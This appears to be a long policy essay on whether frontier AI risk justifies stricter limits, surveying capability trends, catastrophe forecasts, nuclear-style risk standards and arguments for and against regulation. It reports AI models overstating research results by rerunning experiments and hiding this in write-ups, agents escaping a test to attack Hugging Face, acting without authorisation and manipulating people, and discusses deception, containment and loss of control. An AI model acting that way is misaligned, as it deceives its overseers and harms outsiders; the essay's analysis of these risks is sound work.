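Most of these tasks are in software, with answers that a computer can check. Models did worse when METR tried tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks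 their models could finish 80% of the time. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Whether models can do AI research matters most for the fear of recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a better way of improving an already trained model, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared their methods with one that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slowness. Fable's method did not help.

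Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then barely mentioning this in their write-ups or leaving it out. A company using them for research would have to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still fell short. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering, but the researchers whose questions they worked on rejected the results.

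Yet AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's scores on a set of benchmarks had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of this but had no decisive evidence. Its broader estimate put the speed-up at about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

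These findings are compatible, because a model can make researchers much faster by writing their code while they still choose what to try. The speed-up may level off if choosing well stays difficult for AI, but if that becomes easy, an AI company could lose its main reason to keep people involved in the research.

Models' poor judgement is less reassuring about other dangers, such as hacking. Breaking into a computer is the kind of task that models do best, because the agent can tell at once whether it has worked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so for a muddled reason but still got in.

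### Surveys and forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 experts on various threats and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. For several months they made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, with prizes for persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, their figures were 12% and 2.1%. The debates hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

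Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. The superforecasters' error is some reason to doubt their low figure for extinction. But when the institute checked the forecasts whose outcomes were known, people who worried more about extinction had been no more accurate than people who worried less.

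In 2023, the research project AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, and well over a third of them put it at 10% or more. About 15% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, and the rest may have had different views.

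The best recent figures come from a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, they estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median estimate was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The experts thought such a catastrophe would be much more likely if AI progressed quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, their median estimate of the risk by 2050 is 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. This supports the case for slowing AI down, although the experts were comparing scenarios and didn't estimate the effect of any policy. A law that delayed the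 same systems by a few years might reduce the risk by much less than the difference between these estimates.

Experts and superforecasters also thought a smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 uses almost the same death toll in its definition of catastrophic risk, so people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may be thinking of events that differ in size by a factor of millions.

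The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast of four leading models in September was a 6% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The best models are now about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve soon. However, their knowledge of this subject comes largely from what people have written, so their agreement with worried experts adds little new evidence.

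More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio led and over 30 countries backed. They judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to escape human control in a lasting way, but were improving at the relevant skills. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was, and the report gives no single figure. Five months later, the attack on Hugging Face came closer to a lasting loss of control than any earlier public incident, though it did not amount to one.

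In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This is good evidence that the worry is no longer a fringe view. It is not good evidence of how large the risk is, because a researcher might want to slow down whether they put the chance of disaster at 50% or 1%.

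### Why the estimates differ so much

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this way, because there have been no superintelligent systems and humanity has never gone extinct. Even a perfect safety record would be weak evidence of safety, because people can only observe a history in which they survived.

To estimate the risk from superintelligence, forecasters look for similar past events, and their choice of comparison largely determines their estimate. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But many species have died out after a more intelligent one arrived, including a large share of the big mammals that early humans hunted, which suggests a high risk. Superintelligence would be both a technology and a more intelligent rival, so there is no neutral way to choose between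 these comparisons.

Another approach is to break the risk into steps and multiply their probabilities. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for an AI takeover by 2070. His six steps included whether companies could build sufficiently capable systems by then, and whether it would be much harder to make them safe than to make them useful. He gave the steps probabilities between 40% and 95%, which multiplied to about 5%:

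0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

If someone thinks each of Carlsmith's six steps is half as likely as he did, the total falls to about 0.08%, 64 times lower than his original estimate. Most people could not say with confidence which set of numbers was better. Reviewers who worked through the same steps reached totals ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to over 10%.

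Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. The 2023 survey asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and others how likely this was to happen specifically because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet the median answer was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. Answers about timing were inconsistent in the same way. The researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, but those asked about automating every occupation gave a date of 2116.

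The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect in a separate experiment with American college graduates. Those asked for a percentage gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, and their median was 1 in 30 million. People rarely think about very small probabilities, so they may say 1% or 2% when they mean "unlikely".

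People also use the same number for different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's 25% as his estimate of human extinction, but in the 2025 interview where he gave it, he was talking about things going "really, really badly". Other warnings give no number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term, but "meaningful" could mean closer to 1% or closer to 30%.

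The most dramatic recent result reflects a loose definition of catastrophe. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that 18 of the 24 each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, whereas the panel just described put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, Noetel's experts counted anything that killed over a million people, cost more than $100 billion or severely damaged democracy or privacy. Americans alone reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, which is already about a fifth of the financial threshold.

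Sceptics argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe should be disregarded. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific but is not based on data. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the case more fully in 2024. They wrote that a forecaster with no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from is only putting a number on an intuition, and that governments should not base policy on such numbers.

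Nobody should treat an estimate of 10% as a measurement, but the same is true of low estimates. Ball's 0.01% has no more data behind it than Tegmark's figure of over 90%. Kaplan calls talk of runaway superintelligence unsupported speculation, but his confidence that it won't happen rests mainly on the argument that all processes of improvement eventually level off. Even if they do, AI might level off far above human ability.

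### AI risk by nuclear standards

Under the British nuclear limits, a risk to one person is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Forecasts about AI are easier to compare with these limits when converted to the risk for one person in one year.

If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, each person's risk of dying this way is about 1 in 1,000 per year. That is ten times the level that the regulators call unacceptable.

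In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction over the 78 years to 2100. Spread evenly, this is about 0.005% per year, or 1 in 20,000. That is half the "unacceptable" level but about fifty times the "broadly acceptable" one. A nuclear operator whose risk fell between those two levels would have to reduce it where practicable.

If a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of dying in it is at least a tenth of the chance that it happens. The table applies this minimum to the forecasts for 2050, on the assumption that every risk is spread evenly over its period.

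| Estimate | Chance | Risk of death per person per year | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, extinction within ten years | Over 10% | Over 1 in 100 | Yes |
| Illustration, extinction within ten years | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| AI experts in 2022, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | Yes |
| AI models in 2026, catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | At least 1 in 4,000 | Yes |
| Expert panel in 2026, catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid | 5% | At least 1 in 5,000 | Yes |
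| Expert panel in 2026, catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | At least 1 in 12,000 | Unclear |
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | No |

The verdict depends on whose estimates one accepts. In 2022, the experts and superforecasters had months to read each other's arguments, but their estimates still fell on opposite sides of the line. All the estimates in the table are far above the "broadly acceptable" level, although the college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million is far below it.

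The timing of the risk matters almost as much. Few people think AI was as risky in 2022 as it will be when systems are much more capable. If the superforecasters' 0.38%, the lowest estimate in the table, all fell within a single decade, the annual risk in that decade would be about 1 in 2,600, well above the line for acceptable risk.

The comparison with nuclear power is also flawed. The figures for AI are opinions that aren't based on failure records, and Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". The nuclear limit applies to one plant, while the forecasts cover every AI company in the world. If ten companies contributed equally to a total risk of 1 in 1,000, each would contribute 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit for one plant.

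In another way the nuclear limit may be too lenient for AI, because it doesn't depend on how many people die at once, and an extinction would leave no survivors and no later generations. Rules for large accidents don't solve this problem. The old Dutch guideline, which became stricter with the square of the number of deaths, would require an accident that killed eight billion people to happen less than once in 10²² years, which no engineer could demonstrate.

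Any particular limit would also remove only part of the estimated risk from AI as a whole. If the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 2%, and a cap on training in one country would reduce it only to 1.9% because companies elsewhere would carry on, the case for the cap depends on the reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

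## Do the stakes justify treating frontier AI differently from other technologies?

Airliners and nuclear plants can kill many people at once, and governments manage both with licences, tests and inspections. Anyone who thinks AI is about as dangerous can ask for rules about as strict. Supporters of the exceptional-stakes argument want to go further. Their full case has five premises and a conclusion:

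1. Nobody could undo the worst outcome, so society could not learn from a first disaster.
2. No developer could pay for the damage, so lawsuits and insurance do not deter enough.
3. The people at risk have not consented and cannot opt out.
4. The danger can arise during research, so approval before sale comes too late.
5. AI may improve faster than the law can respond.
6. Therefore governments may limit frontier AI more strictly, or earlier, than they limit other technologies.

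Few advocates use all five premises. Tegmark relies mostly on irreversibility, and Amodei on speed. The choice matters because a premise that justifies a tougher safety standard may not support a cap on research.

### Learning from disaster

Flying became safe partly because engineers studied crashes. After the 737 MAX accidents, for example, regulators and Boeing could find the fault and fix it. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to fix anything, and if people permanently lost control of AI, they might understand their mistake but be unable to correct it.

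This reasoning applies only to the very worst outcomes. If an AI-assisted cyberattack killed 5,000 people, governments could investigate it and change the law, as they did after Chernobyl. Society could learn from most of what California's SB 53 counts as a catastrophe. Another technology, mirror bacteria, might also have a worst case that nobody could reverse.

Narayanan and Kapoor develop the fullest objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and one that will change the world gradually, over decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

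"AI as Normal Technology" argues that warnings will come long before a disaster. It gives the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or steals to do so. Its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. Organisations try out new systems on minor jobs before trusting them with important ones, so they would never put a machine that took orders this literally in charge of a factory.

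A more capable AI system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. Better-protected computer networks would limit the damage if a deceptive model went undetected.

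They also call this kind of catastrophe a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to putting risks in this category and then giving them low priority. Astronomers did not give the asteroid low priority, since the international warning network issued a formal alert once the chance of impact passed 1%. But the alert led to more observation, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want for AI. The comparison fails for a different reason. Astronomers can study an asteroid without increasing the danger, whereas some of the evidence about advanced AI will come only from building it.

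In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that their prediction about warnings held up in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents became notorious while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce, and within months OpenAI had paused some training and Anthropic had delayed its next model.

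That is evidence for their view, though OpenAI overlooked the early signs for weeks and nearly missed the warning. People would also see a series of clumsy incidents in the years before agents learned to hide what they were doing. Early warnings make a sudden, irreversible disaster less likely only if a company notices them and stops.

### Paying for the damage

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected damage is $1 trillion. But the company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, and no insurer could cover the other $99 trillion. The company's own expected loss is therefore only $10 billion, and an owner who cared only about money would spend no more than that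 to remove the risk.

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains each outcome. But they admit that it is little comfort that the market punishes carelessness if a careless company is powerful enough to destroy civilisation when it fails. They see this as a reason to prevent any company from becoming so powerful.

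AI executives may not be careful enough, even though they would also die in an extinction. An executive who believes that a less careful rival will build the system anyway can reasonably decide to build it first. Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that when a danger is so uncertain, developers can easily persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time. The founders of an AI company also stand to gain far more than the billions of other people who would run the same risk.

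Criminal law can deter people who would not be deterred by bankruptcy, because the threat of prison does not depend on how much money a company has. In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He quotes Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who points out that prosecutors can already charge chief executives for creating and releasing dangerous products. The threat of prosecution works well against harms that leave the courts working, such as an intrusion into another company's computers, and it weakens the case for special rules on such harms. It does much less to prevent a disaster that the executive sincerely believes will not happen.

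The nuclear industry could not pay for its worst possible accident. American law limits how much reactor operators must pay, which makes it easier to run a plant, and the government relies on licences and inspections to keep reactors safe. The risk that victims would not be fully compensated is therefore a good reason to regulate before an accident, but societies have lived with that risk for decades without banning nuclear power.

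### Consent

Airline passengers choose to fly, and volunteers in a drug trial consent to take part. Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept a risk of extinction from AI, and they cannot avoid it by refusing to use chatbots or by moving elsewhere.

But most people have not consented to cars either. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, notes that cars killed 39,254 Americans in 2024, 7,080 of them pedestrians. He borrows a thought experiment from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who asked his students whether they would let an evil god improve everyone's life in return for killing a thousand random young people each year. Almost all of them said no. Calabresi then asked how the offer differed from the car, which at the time was killing about 55,000 Americans a year.

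A society that required everyone's consent to every risk could not have roads. Instead, regulators usually set stricter limits on risks that people haven't consented to. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, who are paid and know something of the danger. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000.

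The best reason to think that consent is a bigger problem for AI than for cars is that most people whom an American AI company might endanger cannot vote in America, whereas pedestrians can vote for the politicians who set speed limits. Carbon emissions and nuclear weapons also endanger people who cannot vote in the country responsible for them.

Opponents of strict limits can also appeal to consent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this explains much of the anger about California's first AI safety bill, whose supporters assumed a danger that many of its opponents did not believe in.

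This is a serious objection to a ban, but the same principle also protects the public from AI companies. A company's belief that its next model is safe is also controversial, and reasonable people can reject it. If the company acts on that belief, it exposes everyone else to a risk they have not consented to. Patients whom an AI-discovered drug would have saved have not consented to a ban either. Someone has to decide for people who disagree. Bengio, discussing whether companies should publish powerful models, said that elected governments should decide, not chief executives. Giving governments that decision still leaves open whether the limit should be strict.

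### Danger before release

A government could act on all the concerns above by testing AI models before companies sell them, as it does with medicines. Limits on research need a further reason, which is that the danger can arise inside the company before a model is sold.

Stix and colleagues describe why a check before sale might never happen. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers in the industry, so a company whose model can do their job may gain more by keeping the model to itself and pulling further ahead than by selling it. Some advanced systems might therefore be used only inside the company that built them.

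The companies are already moving in that direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. However, METR's much lower estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is a better guide, because more code does not mean proportionally more progress.

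Until July, the case for treating AI as a normal technology was strongest on the question of stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes a method, such as a new language model, from an application built with it and from its adoption by people and firms. They argue that both the benefits and the risks come mainly from use. On this view, a model that controls nothing can't hurt anyone, however capable it is, so the speed of research hardly matters.

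They add that people should worry about an agent's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, rather than its intelligence, which does not confer power by itself. Modern humans have much the same brains as their ancestors but are vastly more powerful because they have better tools. On this view, safety depends on keeping capable AI systems from acquiring power. Computer security already has methods for this, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Companies would want these precautions anyway, since an AI system that makes uncontrolled mistakes is bad for business.

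OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. The model had not gone on sale, and nobody had meant to give it power over anything. Other cases followed, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* counts three recent incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real systems without specific authorisation. In one, a Claude agent manipulated people during a cyber test that Britain's AI Security Institute had permitted.

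Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their position accordingly. They write that they gave too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still regard the incidents mainly as security failures, and say that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in controlling agents, which they think will do more good than investment in alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend.

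It is therefore no longer seriously disputed that AI research can harm outsiders before a product exists. Whether it can cause a catastrophe at that stage depends largely on recursive self-improvement.

Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligence and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He thinks AI companies avoid this difficulty by claiming that AI will work out how to do it, an idea futurists have repeated since the 1960s. The idea is old, as he says, but an old idea can still prove workable. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction nine years before anyone built a reactor. The experiments in which models failed to match human researchers support Newport better than the idea's age does.

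Bengio replies that AI would have to match the best people only at AI research, not at everything. A company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of one trained system day and night, and he thinks AI might go from human level to superintelligence within months. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a gradual increase in automation more likely than a sudden leap, and note that AI development already relies heavily on AI. In its own paper, Anthropic says only that full self-improvement has not arrived, is not inevitable, and could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

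The two dangers call for different rules. A break-out is a failure of containment, and regulators can respond by requiring sealed test environments, monitoring and permission for risky experiments. These rules don't limit how capable a model a company can train. To justify a cap on the models themselves, advocates must also show that beyond some level of ability no available containment would hold, or that AI systems would improve each other faster than people could check them. The summer's incidents make the claim about containment more plausible because much weaker models got out, although the environment they escaped was poorly guarded.

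### Speed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. Bengio argues that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up, while nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. He concludes that governments should start setting them up before the evidence is complete.

AI models could become much more capable before a law regulating them takes effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. The best public models can now complete software tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in those 18 months, to roughly 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, and it describes tasks with checkable answers better than work that needs judgement.

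In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think such trends are a misleading guide to how quickly the world changes. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they benefited much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise their workers. Surveys found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they point out that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Change is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years, because developers could only move them onto harder roads gradually.

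They also expect research to be slowed because computing power is expensive and AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. For decades, researchers did this while neglecting neural networks, which all of today's leading models use. If AI spreads through the economy this slowly, legislators have time to see problems and respond.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion. It argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that a gradual start does not make AI like earlier technologies. Hacking, for example, can affect people who never chose to use the AI involved. A hospital has to decide to buy a diagnostic tool, but nobody at Hugging Face decided to adopt OpenAI's agents. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they had given too little weight to how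 uneven its abilities are.

Another of their predictions has been more accurate so far. In 2025 they wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The best models are now about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve soon, which is close to the limit they predicted but not beyond it.

So slow adoption is a good reason not to rush laws about AI in medicine or banking, but it doesn't justify waiting to address dangers that don't depend on adoption. Even for those dangers, legislators can give officials powers in advance to use when evidence appears, so slow legislation doesn't force a government to choose a strict limit today. The Trump administration's use of existing export controls against two Anthropic models shows that this approach can be fast but risks arbitrary decisions.

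### The nuclear analogy

People who want exceptional rules for AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The similarities these works cite are substantial. AI and nuclear technology both came out of scientific breakthroughs, can do great good and great harm, and affect the balance of power between countries. Nuclear weapons are also the closest thing to a precedent for a technology that might cause a global catastrophe.

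In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make America's lead permanent. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review are encouraged that great powers discussed such a plan at all. Others conclude that rivals will never think it fair to freeze a race while one country is ahead. China might see much the same unfairness in a treaty that capped new training runs but let American companies keep using the best existing models.

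The differences are large too. Uranium is a physical material that inspectors can detect by its radioactivity. A trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, and once it is on the internet nobody can recall every copy. Governments ran the early nuclear projects, while private companies build frontier AI. After Hiroshima no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do, but governments do not agree about what superintelligence could do.

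Several researchers therefore suggest controlling the advanced chips that companies need for training, much as governments control uranium. Chips are easier to control because few companies make them, but they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them achieves less once a finished model has leaked. Mauricio Baker, whose study Hatz includes, thinks AI verification could become no harder than the nuclear arms verification that inspectors have already managed, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

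Some of these differences strengthen the case for stricter limits, and others weaken it. Easy copying makes AI harder to control, but it also makes it more valuable to act before a dangerous model exists, because copies can't be recalled once they spread. General use means that limits sacrifice more benefits. A country that gives up a reactor can get electricity from gas or wind instead, but restricting a model because it might help a terrorist also restricts its use for translating documents and suggesting new drugs. No nuclear treaty has required countries to give up such broad benefits.

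The nuclear comparison also depends on whether people mean weapons or power. Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their essay, argue that nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents. Countries raced to build bombs, but they did not race to build unsafe reactors, since an accident mostly hurts the country where it happens. That reasoning fits a faulty medical program in one country's hospitals, but not an escaped AI agent, which can attack computers anywhere. Even for reactors the reasoning is imperfect, since Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders.

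Hatz defends the nuclear analogy as a source of concepts such as deterrence, examples of failed policies, and a wider sense of what governments might consider. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. But the argument "we did it for nuclear weapons, so we should do it for AI" does require a close resemblance, particularly in how much damage the technology can do. Establishing that resemblance requires evidence about AI, which nuclear history cannot provide.

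### False alarms

Even if every premise is partly true, governments may do more harm than good by acting on a frightening forecast. Lind's title compares the fear of extinction from AI with panic over Covid, and his subtitle calls rushed regulation bad regulation. Sinha (2026) observes in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that worries about AI safety have taken over public debate roughly once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments.

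China's one-child policy is a worse example than Covid. Around 1980 the missile scientist Song Jian and his colleagues calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. The projection helped persuade the government to adopt the policy, although birth rates had already fallen steeply. Officials enforced it with fines, sterilisations and forced abortions, and it lasted for 35 years.

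Covid itself is a more awkward case for Lind. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. More than a million died despite restrictions and vaccines, so the forecast was not absurd. Some of the measures were still excessive. Many American school districts kept classrooms closed into 2021, although Denmark had reopened its primary schools in April 2020. But some early warnings have proved worth acting on. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed to cut the use of these gases, before anyone had measured much harm to people, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

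These cases show that a measure does the most harm when officials keep it after the evidence has changed, but they do not show that alarming forecasts are usually wrong. Spray cans were also easy to replace, while children and schooling are not. A limit on AI research would be closer to a limit on schooling in this respect.

Lind also argues that there is no "one" AI. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, and thinks both comprehensive regulation and industry self-regulation wrongly treat it as a single technology. He has a good case for harms that occur within one of these fields. But a model being tested belongs to none of them and can still do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, came out of a laboratory exercise.

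Some sceptics compare worrying about extinction from AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt that God exists. They object that this reasoning lets a tiny probability justify anything. Bengio replied in 2024 that the probabilities are not tiny, since the median estimate in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, and that losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable. His reply works for someone who accepts figures of that size. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million can still object that the argument depends entirely on the size of the disaster.

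He concedes that there is no quantitative model of the risk and that expert estimates are not enough to determine policy. But he thinks the estimates are worth taking seriously, alongside reasoning that needs no numbers, such as asking what would happen if someone gave a superintelligent system a dangerous goal. This is a sound reply to people who would ignore the risk because nobody can measure it, but it is much less helpful to an official choosing between an audit and a ban.

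Bengio would rather find a cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone's death. Most people would agree with him if the delay were short and certain to remove the risk. A cap that lasted twenty years and removed only a small part of the risk would be much harder to justify, and patients would die during the delay. Bengio responds to the fear that China would overtake a cautious West by arguing that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country. This gives China and the West a reason to agree on limits, though either side might still cheat.

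He generally holds that, given the stakes, people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He is right about that, but someone can worry a great deal and still think a particular limit is excessive. The need for strong evidence of safety therefore doesn't justify a ban by itself.

### What each premise supports

Someone may accept that the worst outcome is irreversible, that nobody could pay for the damage and that the people at risk have not consented, but think the danger begins only when a company releases a model. That person has good reason to want a stricter safety standard for AI than for cars or toasters. The government could set a very low limit on acceptable risk and require the company to prove that it meets the limit when it applies to sell the model, without restricting the research.

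Nuclear power already has strict rules, for reasons similar to those for limiting frontier AI. The people living near a reactor have not all agreed to the risk, and the operator could not pay for the worst accident. Irreversibility would justify a stricter standard for AI than for nuclear power, but only in proportion to the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control. Someone who fears cyberattacks and blackouts but not extinction has no reason to support stricter rules than those for reactors.

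The case for limiting research also depends on the premise that research itself is dangerous. A modest version of that premise has been hard to deny since July 2026, and it justifies rules about containment, monitoring and tests before internal use, even for someone who doesn't believe superintelligence is possible. These rules would be no stricter than those virologists and test pilots already follow. A cap on capability, or a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems, depends on the stronger claim that containment will fail or that progress will outrun people's ability to check it. The evidence for that claim consists of trends, forecasts and a few alarming incidents. It is strong enough to justify preparing such a limit, and perhaps a short delay, but it is much weaker support for a permanent ban.

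The speed of AI progress mainly affects when a government should act. If AI improves quickly, officials need to have legal powers and technical staff in place before they are needed. But fast progress towards something harmless would not justify a limit.

Someone can also reject the argument about catastrophe and still want AI laws. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against premature legislation does not extend to harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. For those harms, the ordinary comparison with other products is enough, without an agreed estimate of the chance of extinction.

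## Would strict limits work, and would milder measures do as well?

A limit on frontier AI research passes the suitability test only if it reduces the danger, however great that danger may be. It doesn't have to remove all the risk, but it would achieve very little if rivals abroad carried on with the same work, or if companies at home did it where inspectors couldn't see.

### Rivals abroad

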